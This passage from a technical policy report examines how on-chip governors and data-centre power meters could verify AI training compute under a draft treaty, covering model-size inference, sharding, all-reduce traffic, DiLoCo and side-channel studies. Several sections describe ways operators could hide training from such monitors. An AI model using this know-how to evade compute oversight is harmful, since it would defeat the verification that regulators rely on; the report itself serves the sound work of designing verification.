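Compute limits avoid that problem, but two limits can classify the same training differently. DeepSeek had trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 840 billion added less than 6%. If another company had done the same added training, it would have remained far below the Commission's one-third threshold. But V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token, so the added training took about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly twice what the draft treaty would allow for further training of an old model.

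### One week on one chip

Suppose an H100 loads a checkpoint, runs ordinary full-parameter training steps for a week at half its top speed, and sends out the new weights. The chip has performed about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. If its governor has only that total, any of the histories below could have produced it. The first four involve the 8-billion-weight model above, and the last involves a much larger one.

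| What the week belonged to | Chips | All chips' compute that week (FLOP) | Earlier compute behind the weights (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company adapts another developer's model to legal documents | 8 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| The model's developer runs a mid-training stage | 200 | 6 × 10^22 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| The model's developer completes the last of eight weeks of pretraining | 300 | 9 × 10^22 | 6.3 × 10^23 |
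| Another company trains the finished model on a new language | 1,000 | 3 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| A frontier developer completes the last of 13 weeks of pretraining | 20,000 | 6 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^25 |

A kernel log might rule out the frontier run, whose layers would probably have different dimensions, but the first four jobs could use matrices of the same shapes. If the governor hashed the checkpoint and a verifier compared the hash with a list of published models, a match would rule out the last week of pretraining. It would not distinguish the legal adaptation from the language training, because both start from the finished model.

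Under the Commission's test, the company doing the language training becomes a provider because it uses 42% of the original compute, while the company doing the legal adaptation does not because it uses 0.3%.

How mid-training is classified can depend on facts about the companies involved. When the model's own developer does it, it is part of the same model's lifecycle. If another company did the same work, it would use about 8% of the original compute, too little to make that company a provider. But if the company could neither learn nor estimate the original compute, the fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP would apply, and the work would exceed it.

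## Inferring the size of a model from one chip

A regulator would want to know a model's size mainly because the size and the number of training tokens together give the training compute. If the whole model is on one chip, a governor can work out its size almost exactly. Most large models don't fit on one chip, and a governor may then have access to less than a hundredth of the weights. In that case, the dimensions of the matrices on the chip are the best local evidence of the model's size. They can also rule out some explanations of the workload, because larger models usually have wider layers.

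### A whole model on one chip

The simplest estimate uses memory. Let M be the memory in use, R the part that holds something other than weights, and b the number of bytes stored per weight. The number of weights, N, is then

N = (M − R) / b.

If R is unknown, a governor can set it to zero to get an upper limit on the number of weights. For an H100 with full memory, that limit is 40 billion weights at 16 bits each, 80 billion at 8 bits or 160 billion at 4 bits. Ordinary training stores about 16 bytes per weight, which lowers the limit to 5 billion. The same memory reading can therefore give limits that differ by a factor of 32, depending on the number format and whether the chip is training.

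Inference software also tends to reserve memory before it needs it. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, reserves about 90% of a chip's memory by default and later fills much of it with caches. The memory reading on an H100 would therefore be about 72 gigabytes whether the model has 8 billion weights or 30 billion. The amount of data that arrives over PCIe while the model loads is a better guide to its size. At 16 bits per weight, that is about 16 gigabytes for the smaller model and 60 for the larger.

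The chip's memory doesn't limit the size of the model if the software keeps some weights in the server's main memory and sends them to the chip when it needs them. But this is slow. At 64 gigabytes a second, roughly the maximum for an H100's PCIe connection, sending all the weights of a model with 405 billion 16-bit weights would take about 13 seconds for each pass.

Another estimate uses memory traffic. Each time an ordinary language model generates a token, the chip reads all the weights once, along with the cached results for earlier tokens:

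bytes read per pass = N × b + c × K,

where K is the number of tokens in the caches and c is the cache size per token. For standard designs,

c = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number.

Each key-value head stores two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, so the formula starts with 2. The 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, so it stores about 131 kilobytes per token at 16 bits per number.

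If 32 users each have a conversation of 8,192 tokens, each pass reads 16 gigabytes of weights and 34 gigabytes of caches. A governor that attributed all 50 gigabytes to weights would estimate that the model has 25 billion weights instead of 8 billion. It can correct for this because only the cache traffic grows as conversations get longer. At 4,096 tokens per user, a pass reads 33 gigabytes. A line through these two readings gives 16 gigabytes at zero tokens, which is the size of the weights.

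A governor that can't count the bytes a chip reads can time each pass instead. An H100 can read at most 33.5 gigabytes in 10 milliseconds, so a pass that takes 10 milliseconds uses at most about 17 billion 16-bit weights. The governor has to time passes rather than tokens because some services have a small model draft several tokens, which the main model then checks in one pass.

The most accurate method is to add up the matrices. In the Llama 3 design, each layer has

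2d² + 2dk + 3df

weights. Here d is the model's width, k is the combined width of the keys (1,024 in all three models below), and f is the width of the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and holds most of the weights. Two further tables, one at each end of the model, translate between tokens and numbers. Each has d weights for every token in the vocabulary of 128,000. The table below applies the formulas to the dimensions in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's description of these models.

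| Model | Layers | Width (d) | Feed-forward width (f) | Calculated weights | Cache per token at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 14,336 | 8.0 billion | 0.13 MB |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 28,672 | 70.5 billion | 0.33 MB |
| Llama 3 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 53,248 | 405.8 billion | 0.52 MB |

This count doesn't depend on the number format, the caches or any reserved memory. But the governor must count each weight matrix exactly once. Identical layers launch identical kernels, so it needs the weights' addresses to tell them apart, and training uses each matrix in three products. The cache size is a much weaker clue, because it grows only fourfold from the smallest model to the largest, while the number of weights grows fiftyfold.

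### What sharding leaves on each chip

Engineers can split a model across chips in several ways, and each leaves a different fragment on a chip. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) defines most of the standard methods.

In data parallelism, every chip has a complete copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. Tensor parallelism cuts individual matrices into slices, so several chips work on the same layer at once. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip some of the layers, and intermediate results pass from chip to chip. Some models have layers that contain many alternative subnetworks, called experts, and expert parallelism places different experts on different chips.

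In fully sharded data parallelism, each chip permanently stores only a small piece of every matrix. Just before computing a layer, it collects the rest of that layer's matrices from the other chips, and it usually discards them afterwards.

| Kind of sharding | Weights stored on one chip | Weight matrices in its kernel log |
|---|---|---|
| Data | All of them | Every matrix at full size |
| Tensor | A slice of each matrix | Every layer, but with narrower matrices |
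| Pipeline | A few layers | Full-sized matrices from those layers only |
| Expert | A few experts from each layer | Full-sized experts, but only a few of them |
| Fully sharded data | A small piece of each matrix | Every matrix at full size |

If 64 chips train an 8-billion-weight model using the method in the last row, each permanently stores only 0.25 gigabytes of 16-bit weights, which on its own would suggest a model with 125 million weights. But each chip multiplies by the full matrices of every layer during a training step, so a governor with a kernel log can calculate the model's full size.

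### One chip out of 16,384

Developers of the largest models combine several of these methods. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. In the main configuration at that scale, it used 8-way tensor parallelism, 16-way pipeline parallelism and 128-way data parallelism, so each copy of the model was spread over 8 × 16 = 128 chips. If the weights were split evenly, each chip held about 3.2 billion of them, or 6.3 gigabytes at 16 bits, which is less than a tenth of the chip's memory.

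Meta also used fully sharded data parallelism, mainly to divide the gradients and optimizer data among the 128 copies. After collecting its 3.2 billion weights for the forward pass, each chip kept them until the backward pass to avoid collecting them again. The governor's log would therefore contain products with these weights, but never with the other 402 billion.

The fragment on the chip gives conflicting evidence about the model's size. A full feed-forward matrix has 16,384 rows and 53,248 columns, and the chip's slice has all the rows but only 6,656 of the columns. The number of rows suggests a very large model, while the total number of weights on the chip fits a small one. Counting operations doesn't resolve the conflict, because the chip performs about 19 billion FLOP for each token it processes, the same as a chip training a complete model with 3.2 billion weights.

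The governor can also use the shapes of the matrices to estimate how many chips share each layer. In most standard designs, the query matrix in the attention part of each layer is square. On this chip it would have 16,384 rows and 2,048 columns, which suggests that seven other chips hold the rest. If the governor multiplies its count by eight, it gets about 25.5 billion weights, which is the true size of the eight layers that most chips held part of.

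The model's other 118 layers are harder to infer, because the shape of one layer doesn't determine how many others there are. Waiting time might help. Chips in a pipeline are idle at the beginning and end of each step, and Meta gives the ratio of this idle time to useful time as

(P − 1) / (V × M),

where P is the number of pipeline stages, V is the number of separate groups of layers on each chip, and M is the number of small batches in a step. With two groups and 16 small batches, the ratio is 0.47 for 16 stages and 0.22 for eight. A governor could count V and M in its log, measure the idle time and solve for P. The answer would be rough, because chips also wait for slow networks and slow neighbours.

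It is also hard to infer a model's size from one chip's share of a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. In Meta's system, each chip's share ranges from 1 megabyte to 4 gigabytes.

### Models that use only some of their weights

Llama 3 is a dense model, so every token passes through all the weights. Many newer models use a mixture of experts instead. *MoEcho* (2025) explains that such a model activates only some of its specialised subnetworks for each input. Its "size" can therefore mean the total number of weights or the number that are active for one token.

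Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, has about 1 trillion weights, about 32 billion of which are active for each token. Sixty of its 61 layers contain 384 experts each, and a small component called the router sends each token to eight of them. Each of these layers also has one expert that processes every token.

A governor might underestimate the size of such a model, the opposite of the error it might make with Llama 3 405B. The model's width is 7,168, less than that of the 70-billion-weight Llama. Kaplan and colleagues' rule of thumb for dense models, 12 × layers × width², would give about 38 billion weights. That is close to the number of active weights, but the true total is more than 25 times as large.

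The chips read more weights in one pass when they process more tokens together. The router selects about 2% of the experts in each layer for each token. If it chose experts evenly and independently, 64 tokens would use about 74% of them and 256 tokens would use more than 99%. An estimate of model size from memory traffic could therefore rise from 32 billion weights to almost 1 trillion as a service gets busier, although the model stays the same.

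When expert parallelism splits a model's experts across many chips, a governor can usually still infer their total size from one chip. Suppose 96 chips share the experts, so each holds four per layer, or about 10.6 billion weights in total. Each chip normally still runs the router for its own tokens, and the router's matrix has one column for every expert in the layer. A governor could multiply the 384 columns by the 60 layers in its log and the 44 million weights in each expert to calculate that the experts contain about 1 trillion weights.

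Whether to use a model's active or total weight count depends on the purpose. Training compute depends on the active weights, so using Kimi's total would overstate it roughly thirtyfold. The total determines how much memory the model needs. At 4 bits per weight, Kimi takes up about 500 gigabytes, which fits in a server with eight H100s.

### What outsiders have recovered

Companies often keep their models' architectures secret, and security researchers have studied how an outsider with access to one chip could discover them. Some of these attacks can only pick a model from a known list. *Energon* (2025) used a GPU's power and temperature readings to identify the family of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It was right more than 89% of the time on average, and it classified the models' design settings without error. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM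 Inference* (2026) identified the language model on a shared GPU from its PCIe traffic volume.

The same approach works for training. In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, Kim, Lim and colleagues ran a tiny program on a GPU that was training one of 20 known image models. The two programs took turns on the chip, and the researchers used the lengths of the turns to identify the model. The average F1 score, which accounts for both missed and mistaken identifications, was 94.4%, but it fell to 73.7% when other jobs also ran on the chip.

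These results do not show that the attacker measured the model's size. A classifier trained on only 20 models will match a new model to whichever of them it resembles most, even if the new one is a hundred times larger. A regulator worried about unannounced models would need a method that works on architectures nobody has catalogued.

An observer with detailed records can infer a model's size. Some attackers have rebuilt models from PCIe traffic, and others have worked from memory addresses. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) explains that a layer writes its output to memory and the next layer reads it back, so an observer can use these writes and reads to find where each layer ends. The observer can then work out the layers' dimensions from the sizes of the memory blocks.

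Researchers have also measured unfamiliar networks from outside the chip. In 2022, Maia and colleagues did so with a magnetic sensor placed within millimetres of a GPU's power cable. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, replaced the sensor with a radio antenna that works from several metres away. They tested it on five types of consumer GPU, using 260 architectures that were new to their software.

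The software identified the type of layer correctly for 97.6% of the recording time and got 94.0% of the layers' settings right. On average, correcting the recovered list of layers would have taken edits equal to 14% of its length. These scores don't translate directly into an error in the number of weights, because one misread width can change that number more than several missing small layers. When the software was trained on one generation of GPUs and tested on another, its accuracy on layer types averaged only 70.5%.

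All of these networks ran on a single GPU with 8 to 16 gigabytes of memory. If a model were spread over several GPUs, even a perfect reading of one GPU would describe only the part of the model running on it. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the GPUs' signals, but they leave this to future work.

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) tried to recover a model's weights, assuming that the attacker already knew its architecture. With a probe just above the chip, they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image network. From a metre away, they tried to recover three weights of a language model, assuming that the attacker already knew the neighbouring weights. They identified only one. For the other two, the correct value ranked near the top of a list of about 5,000 candidates.

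They also found that when an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, ran a Llama model with 1 billion weights, its radio emissions had a separate burst for each generated token. An outsider who can time each pass from these bursts can apply the bandwidth limit without any access to the chip. The RTX 4090 can read about 1 terabyte a second, so a 10-millisecond pass could read at most about 5 billion 16-bit weights.

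### Testing a claim about size

WAVE, a monitoring system that reads performance counters kernel by kernel, comes closest to what a governor would do, because Xu and colleagues designed it for oversight (*Wave: Leveraging Architecture Observation for Privacy-Preserving Model Oversight*). The published code and data show how the check works (sept-usc, *Wave*, 2026).

The operator claims a minimum or maximum size for its model. The software then searches for an architecture that would violate the claim and still fit the counter readings. If it finds one, the claim fails. A minimum assures cloud customers who have paid for a large model that the provider isn't running a smaller one. A treaty would be more likely to need a maximum.

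The tests use claims 25% below or above the true size. This margin is a test setting, not a measured error. For a model with 8 billion weights, the software should accept a claimed minimum of 6 billion and reject one of 10 billion. The minimum-size tests cover models from the GPT-2, Llama and Qwen families on an H100 and two consumer GPUs. The maximum-size tests include operators who try to make a model look smaller, but the layers in these tests are only 1,024 wide, a sixteenth of the width of those in Llama 3 405B.

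None of the listed tests involves a model sharded across chips. The profiling tool's slowness matters less here, because the minimum-size check uses readings from a single generated token.

### Estimating compute without the size

A regulator that mainly wants to know the training compute could try to measure it directly. One researcher did this on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer with an Nvidia GPU, using its power sensor and a reading of how busy its memory was. The estimate was

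FLOP = (E − m × D − P × t) / r,

where E is the energy used above the idle level, D is the amount of data moved to and from memory, m is the energy cost of moving each unit of data, P is the overhead power, t is the duration, and r is the energy per operation. The researcher set m, P and r using training jobs whose FLOP were already known.

Of 26 small training jobs, 21 kept the GPU busy at least 80% of the time. The researcher calibrated the formula on 14 of these and tested it on the other seven, using 200 random splits. The average error was 4.5%, but in 59% of the splits at least one of the seven estimates was off by more than 10%.

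An error of 4.5% is impressive for such cheap sensors, but the conditions were favourable. All the jobs came from the same program, used 32-bit numbers and ran on the same board, and nobody was trying to make the readings misleading. The energy per operation depends heavily on the number format, so a governor without information about the format could make an error many times larger.

Even an exact FLOP count doesn't determine the model's size. A total of 10^18 FLOP could come from training a model with 1 billion weights on 167 million tokens or one with 10 billion weights on 16.7 million tokens.

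### Lower and upper bounds

A count of the weights a chip uses is a lower bound on the model's size, provided the governor counts each matrix once and all the matrices belong to the same model. The count can show that an operator has broken a size limit, but not that it has complied with one. If a rule capped models at 100 billion weights, a log containing 120 billion different weights would prove a violation. A log containing 3.2 billion would not prove compliance, because the chip could be one of 128 that share a copy of Llama 3 405B.

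| Evidence from one chip | What it establishes | What else is needed for the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Different weights in the kernel log | Lower bound on the model's size | Number of chips per copy and how the model is split |
| Memory in use | Upper bound on the weights stored on the chip | Number format and number of chips per copy |
| Duration of a pass | Upper bound on the weights the chip read from its memory in that pass | Number format, number of chips per copy and share of experts used |
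| Width of the matrices | Neither bound | Number of layers and experts |
| Energy used | Estimate of the chip's FLOP | Number format, token count and number of chips |

Putting an upper bound on the size of the whole model always requires knowing how many chips share one copy of it. With that number, even a chip's memory capacity gives a bound, though it may be loose. If every weight has to be in a chip's memory, 128 H100s can hold at most about 5.1 trillion weights at 16 bits, nearly 13 times the size of Llama 3 405B. Multiplying the 3.2 billion weights on one chip by 128 gives almost exactly the model's actual size, because Meta divided the model nearly evenly.

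Multiplying the number of weights on one chip by all 16,384 chips in the run would overestimate the model's size, at about 52 trillion weights, because it would count the same model 128 times. The regulator does need to multiply by all 16,384 to estimate the run's total compute, because every chip contributes its own operations.

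## Whether a chip can tell that it belongs to a larger training run

Suppose a company uses 10^26 FLOP to train a model on 100,000 accelerators. If they share the work equally, each performs 10^21 FLOP, which takes about 29 days at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or 40% of an H100's top speed. In the same 29 days, a university group with one chip could train a model with 3 billion weights on 56 billion tokens, which also takes about 10^21 FLOP. Governors that counted every operation perfectly would record the same total for the university's chip as for each of the company's. But the company's run uses 100 times the compute at which the draft treaty bans training, and the university's uses a tenth of the compute at which monitoring would start.

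To separate these cases, a governor must determine whether its chip exchanges data with other chips, how many others there are, and whether they all serve the same run. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A chip that runs a chatbot may exchange data with its seven neighbours all day without training anything. In the company's run, a chip may exchange no data with most of the other 99,999 for an hour.

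### How chips add up their gradients

In data parallelism, each copy of the model produces different gradients, and the chips sum them with an all-reduce before the optimizer update so that the copies stay identical. According to *The Life of a Token* (2026), a tutorial on network traffic in training, this all-reduce happens once per update and covers about as many numbers as the model has weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

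If every chip sent its gradients to every other chip, 1,024 chips would each send more than 16 terabytes per update. Software avoids this by arranging the chips in a ring, where each sends only to the next. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) describes the ring as the default all-reduce method that NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, uses in data-parallel training.

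Take three chips, A, B and C, which each hold three gradients and send in the order A to B to C to A.

| | Chip A | Chip B | Chip C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3 | 10, 20, 30 | 100, 200, 300 |
| After step 1 | 1, 2, 303 | 11, 20, 30 | 100, 220, 300 |
| After step 2 | 1, 222, 303 | 11, 20, 333 | 111, 220, 300 |
| After step 3 | 111, 222, 303 | 11, 222, 333 | 111, 220, 333 |
| After step 4 | 111, 222, 333 | 111, 222, 333 | 111, 222, 333 |

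In step 1, A sends its first number, B its second and C its third, and each receiver adds the incoming number to its own. In step 2, each chip passes on the sum it just formed, and every chip then has one finished total. In steps 3 and 4, the chips pass the finished totals round the ring, copying them instead of adding.

With N chips and S bytes of gradients, each chip cuts its gradients into N pieces. The adding phase takes N − 1 steps and the copying phase another N − 1, and each chip sends one piece per step. It therefore sends

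2 × (N − 1)/N × S bytes in 2 × (N − 1) steps.

| Chips (N) | Bytes sent by each chip | Amount if S is 16 GB | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 S | 16.00 GB | 2 |
| 8 | 1.750 S | 28.00 GB | 14 |
| 64 | 1.969 S | 31.50 GB | 126 |
| 1,024 | 1.998 S | 31.97 GB | 2,046 |
| 16,384 | 1.9999 S | 32.00 GB | 32,766 |

The volume barely changes once there are more than a few dozen chips. To distinguish 1,024 chips from 16,384, a governor would have to detect a 0.1% difference and have a value for S that is at least as accurate. Engineers like the ring because its volume stays nearly constant. *Communication optimization strategies for distributed deep neural network training* (2020) cites a 2009 proof that the ring makes the best possible use of bandwidth for an all-reduce.

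### Finding the steps in the traffic

The number of steps is a much better clue because it grows in proportion to N. But the steps all run inside one kernel, so a log of kernel launches doesn't record them. A governor would have to detect them in the traffic on the chip's links.

A chip can learn almost nothing about how many chips are in its group by counting transfers, because the count follows the volume of data it sends. According to *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the NCCL library cuts data to fit buffers of a fixed size, with 512 kibibytes per slot in the mode it uses for large transfers. If each transfer fills one slot, a chip sends about 53,000 pieces when eight chips combine 16 gigabytes of gradients, and about 61,000 when 1,024 chips do.

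The order in which a chip receives pieces of data could reveal N, the number of chips in the ring. In each round of an NCCL operation, a chip receives N − 1 pieces that it adds to its own data, then N − 1 finished pieces that it only copies. A governor that could tell adding from copying could count the additions in one round and add one to get N. However, NCCL splits the data into channels that run in parallel, and each channel has several pieces in progress at once. Hu and colleagues describe dozens of such pipelines running at the same time, which the governor would have to separate. The number of partners a chip has doesn't reveal N, because a chip in a ring of any size sends to one neighbour and receives from another.

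To use NCCL, each chip keeps a record, called a communicator, of the number of chips in its group and its own position in the group. A governor with access to the chip's memory could read this record, but the operator's software writes it, so the governor would still have to check it against the traffic.

The record also covers only one group. A chip that trained Llama 3 405B in Meta's main configuration belonged to groups of 8, 16 and 128 chips, one for each way Meta split the work. A governor that found only the largest group would have underestimated the number of chips in the run by a factor of 128.

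### Exchanges that hide the number of chips

The number of steps for a given number of chips also depends on the algorithm, which NCCL chooses as the job runs. In a tree, chips pass partial sums up to a root, and the total travels back down. *The Life of a Token* gives about 2 × log₂ N steps for N chips, or 20 for 1,024 chips, compared with 2,046 for a ring. The average amount of data each chip moves is the same as in a ring, but the amount for a particular chip depends on its position in the tree. When *Snoopie* (2026), a tool that displays traffic between GPUs, recorded a tree all-reduce on eight GPUs in one server, the first and last GPUs moved less data than the other six.

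*GC3* (2022) describes an "all pairs" method that moves as much data as a ring but takes two steps, however many chips take part. Each chip contacts all the others directly, so a governor could count how many others its chip contacts instead of counting steps.

Large systems often exchange data in layers. *Don't Let a Few Network Failures Slow the Entire AllReduce* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the chips in a server first combine a section of the data on one leading chip over NVLink. The leading chip then exchanges that section with other servers and distributes the result to the other chips in its own server. Each chip leads for a different section.

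With 1,024 chips in 128 servers, each chip sends 1.75S to the other chips in its server and about 0.248S over the network. The traffic within a server is the same for any number of servers. Network traffic per chip rises from 0.125S with two servers to almost 0.25S with 1,024 servers, so it also levels off quickly. A governor that monitored only the NVLink connections could detect the group of eight chips but not the other 1,016.

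Layers also reduce the number of steps. *Communication optimization strategies for distributed deep neural network training* gives

4 × (k − 1) + 2 × (N/k − 1)

steps for a three-phase version with k chips in each group. That comes to 282 steps for the same 1,024 chips, and 28 of them take place within a group of eight. A governor could still infer the number of servers from the other 254 if its chip took part in them and the servers formed a ring.

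Switches that do the adding can remove this clue as well. In an H100 server, all the GPUs connect to a switch that can fetch the corresponding numbers from each of them, add them and return only the total (*MSCCL++*, 2025). Each GPU requests the totals for its own share of the data and then broadcasts them to the rest (*A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network*, 2026). If eight GPUs divide the data equally, each requests an eighth, so the size of the request would still reveal how many chips use that switch.

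Between servers, a chip's traffic may not reveal how many other chips are taking part. *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (2026) describes InfiniBand network switches that intercept the packets of an all-reduce, add up their contents and send back the result. In the simplest case, a chip sends S bytes and receives S bytes regardless of the number of participants. The sum doesn't reveal that number either. If a chip sends the value 1 and receives 111, it can't determine whether the other 110 came from two chips or two hundred.

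Operators have an ordinary reason to use these switches, which is speed. In benchmarks between servers, *Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026) measured a peak of 364 gigabytes a second for NCCL when it added data in the switches within each server and used a tree between servers, compared with 191 when it used a ring. A governor that relied on counting ring steps could therefore stop working after a routine software update.

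### What the exchanged data is for

A chip that exchanges data with other chips could be running either training or inference. Splitting each layer of a model across several chips requires two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass. Inference also requires the forward ones. In a worked example in *The Life of a Token*, eight GPUs perform a 50-megabyte all-reduce every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass, while the gradient all-reduce covers 256 megabytes and happens once per update. *TokenWeave* (2025), a system for faster inference on several GPUs, uses the same switches as training to add up the GPUs' data.

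The most useful evidence is what data enters an all-reduce and how the result is used. If a governor can follow buffers, it may find that the chip's weight gradients go into the sum and that the optimizer then uses the sum to change the weights. In that case, all the chips in the all-reduce have contributed to one set of weights, so by definition they belong to the same training run. The governor can establish this without identifying or locating the other chips, but it may not be able to tell how many there are.

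This test misses some chips in a run. Chips that only generate answers for reinforcement learning exchange no gradients, and neither do chips that finished an earlier stage of training months ago.

The volume of traffic between servers is a cruder clue, but measuring it doesn't require access to the data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured it on two servers with two A100s each. Training sent about 1 gigabyte a second between the servers on average, 100,000 times as much as inference, which sent about 10 kilobytes a second. Two other training workloads averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes a second. Image generation was the most demanding form of inference, peaking at about 0.7 megabytes a second.

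Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect a large gap at full scale too. For DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, they estimate that training requires roughly 100 gigabytes a second of communication for each copy of the model and inference roughly 1 megabyte a second. The gap arises because copies in training have to share their gradients, while copies that answer users don't need to exchange data with each other.

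That explanation applies to traffic between complete copies of a model. Companies often spread one copy of a large model over several servers, which then also exchange data during inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test this setup. They also left out reinforcement learning and LoRA, which involve less gradient traffic. Loading a model onto the chips briefly pushed traffic above their proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second, so a governor would need to recognise such transfers.

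### Training with long periods of silence

Chips don't have to combine their gradients at every step. In a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", several groups of chips called learners each train their own copy of the model. A learner performs H ordinary steps on its own data without contacting the others. The system then calculates how far each copy has moved from the last shared weights and averages the differences:

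Δ = average over all learners of (old shared weights − learner's weights).

A second optimizer uses Δ to produce new shared weights, and the learners continue from those. This divides the total traffic between learners by H. If H is 500 and a step takes 1 to 10 seconds, a learner exchanges no data with the others for 8 to 83 minutes at a time. Chips within a learner still exchange gradients at every step, unless the learner is a single chip.

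Sarbakysh and Moskvin used this method to train a model with 8 billion weights, with one learner on each server and an exchange every 500 steps. Total traffic between the servers fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. There was no traffic most of the time, but each exchange caused a spike of 0.15 to 0.20 gigabytes a second. The monitor detected these spikes, which were far above the level of traffic during inference. But observation has to last long enough to include an exchange, and the 30-second windows that Rahman and Tajdari used to recognise training would usually contain none.

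Newer versions lack even these clear spikes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which learners never wait for each other. The system divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one per step, so the traffic is small and steady. Learners exchange fragments with a synchroniser, which runs on ordinary processors and merges their work, and they don't normally contact each other directly.

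*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a Google paper, reports that its training system needed 0.84 gigabits a second between sites in a simulation with eight data centres, while conventional training needed 198. The system also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Models of up to 9 billion weights performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. These models are small by current standards, but the method isn't limited to them. The paper cites *Covenant-72B*, a 2026 project that pretrained a model with 72 billion weights over the internet.

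A governor on one of these chips would find little direct evidence of the other learners. After every step, the system copies the learner's updated weights into the main memory of its own servers, and the synchroniser collects fragments from there. On the chip's PCIe connection, this copying could look like an ordinary job that saves its progress very often. The returning fragments are more revealing because they overwrite weights that the chip's own optimizer has just calculated. A governor that tracks buffers could detect weight changes that the local gradients don't explain, which would suggest that something outside the learner is contributing. But the synchroniser returns one merged fragment however many learners contributed to it, so the number of learners stays hidden, as it does when a switch does the adding.

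The number may change during training. In one of Google's experiments, the system added learners whenever spare chips were available, so the total varied between 4 and 16. This shortened training by up to 38%.

Related methods weaken other patterns a governor might look for. *AutoLoCo* (2026) varies the interval between exchanges and needs 27% fewer of them than DiLoCo in pretraining. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces the exact average over all learners with partial mixing, so the entire run need not synchronise at once. It was tested on models with up to a billion weights. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) schedules exchanges so that they don't disturb customer-facing services running on the same infrastructure. These methods are meant to save bandwidth and tolerate hardware failures, so a verifier could encounter them at companies with nothing to hide.

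Suppose the company divided its 100,000 chips into eight learners of 12,500 each. The total a governor inferred would depend on the largest group it could identify.

| Largest group identified | Chips | Inferred total (FLOP) | Position under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip itself | 1 | 10^21 | Below monitoring |
| Its server | 8 | 8 × 10^21 | Below monitoring |
| Its learner | 12,500 | 1.25 × 10^25 | Over the ban |
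| The whole run | 100,000 | 10^26 | Over the ban |

Finding the learner would be enough to detect a violation here, unless the company used thousands of small learners, each below the limit.

### The view from the server and the building

A chip has difficulty counting the other chips it works with, but their presence can make training easier to recognise. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 72 runs in which several chips trained copies of a model, and 152 in which the chips split a single model of 7 to 70 billion weights between them. They also tested four ways of disguising training on servers with up to eight chips. Their final classifier detected at least 99.6% of the training under each disguise, even when its training data had not included that disguise. An earlier version had detected as little as 71% under one of the disguises.

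Rahman and Tajdari attribute the high rates to traffic between the chips, which gives the classifier more patterns to detect and the operator more to disguise. Their nine sensor readings don't include NVLink traffic, so the classifier must have detected this traffic indirectly, perhaps through its effect on power or utilisation. The classifier doesn't estimate how many chips are in the group.

A power meter on an entire data centre cannot distinguish individual chips, but it can make their synchronised pauses easier to detect. If 10,000 chips pause at the same moment, the dip in total power is 10,000 times as large as the dip on one chip. Independent random fluctuations partly cancel out, so their total is only about 100 times as large as on one chip. Other things being equal, the shared rhythm is therefore about 100 times clearer in the total than on a single chip.

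Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested this idea in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, published in October 2026. In their simulated data centres, either a large training run or inference made up 90% of the AI load, and the detector looked for the once-a-second rhythm of large runs. This rhythm drifts when chips heat up or a slow component delays the rest, so the detector used an algorithm from sonar that follows a signal as its frequency changes.

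The detector caught at least 96% of the training runs from five minutes of simulated readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% when the rhythm was stable, but only 23% when it drifted moderately. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second.

On a real A100 training alone, the rhythm amounted to only a few watts out of about 370, or 0.4% of the board's power. A lone chip has no other chips to wait for, so it never goes through the quiet phase that makes the rhythm easy to see. In the simulated large runs, power fell by about 30% in that phase. A governor with a fast enough sensor might therefore take deep, regular dips to suggest that the chip is waiting for others, though they wouldn't show how many. No published experiment seems to have tested this.

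The results for whole data centres depend on how realistic the simulation is. Its model of training power uses published measurements, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham had to build their own model of inference power and have not checked it against real recordings. They also tested ways that operators might try to hide the rhythm. The most effective disguise avoided detection in 73% of five-minute windows, but the detector caught 87% of the disguised runs within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, this disguise required 93% more compute to train an equally good model.

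The three researchers warn that a periodic schedule isn't proof of training. Servers that only process prompts under steady demand can have a similar cycle, as can bulk evaluations of a model. The A100's own power management produced a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second whenever its load varied. A verifier could keep a list of such known rhythms for each site, as physicists do when searching for gravitational waves.

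The detector also cannot determine which run a rhythm belongs to or how large that run is. If the company put each of its eight learners in a different data centre, a meter at one site could detect the rhythm of the 12,500 chips there but would give no information about the other 87,500.

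## Facts that have to come from outside the chip

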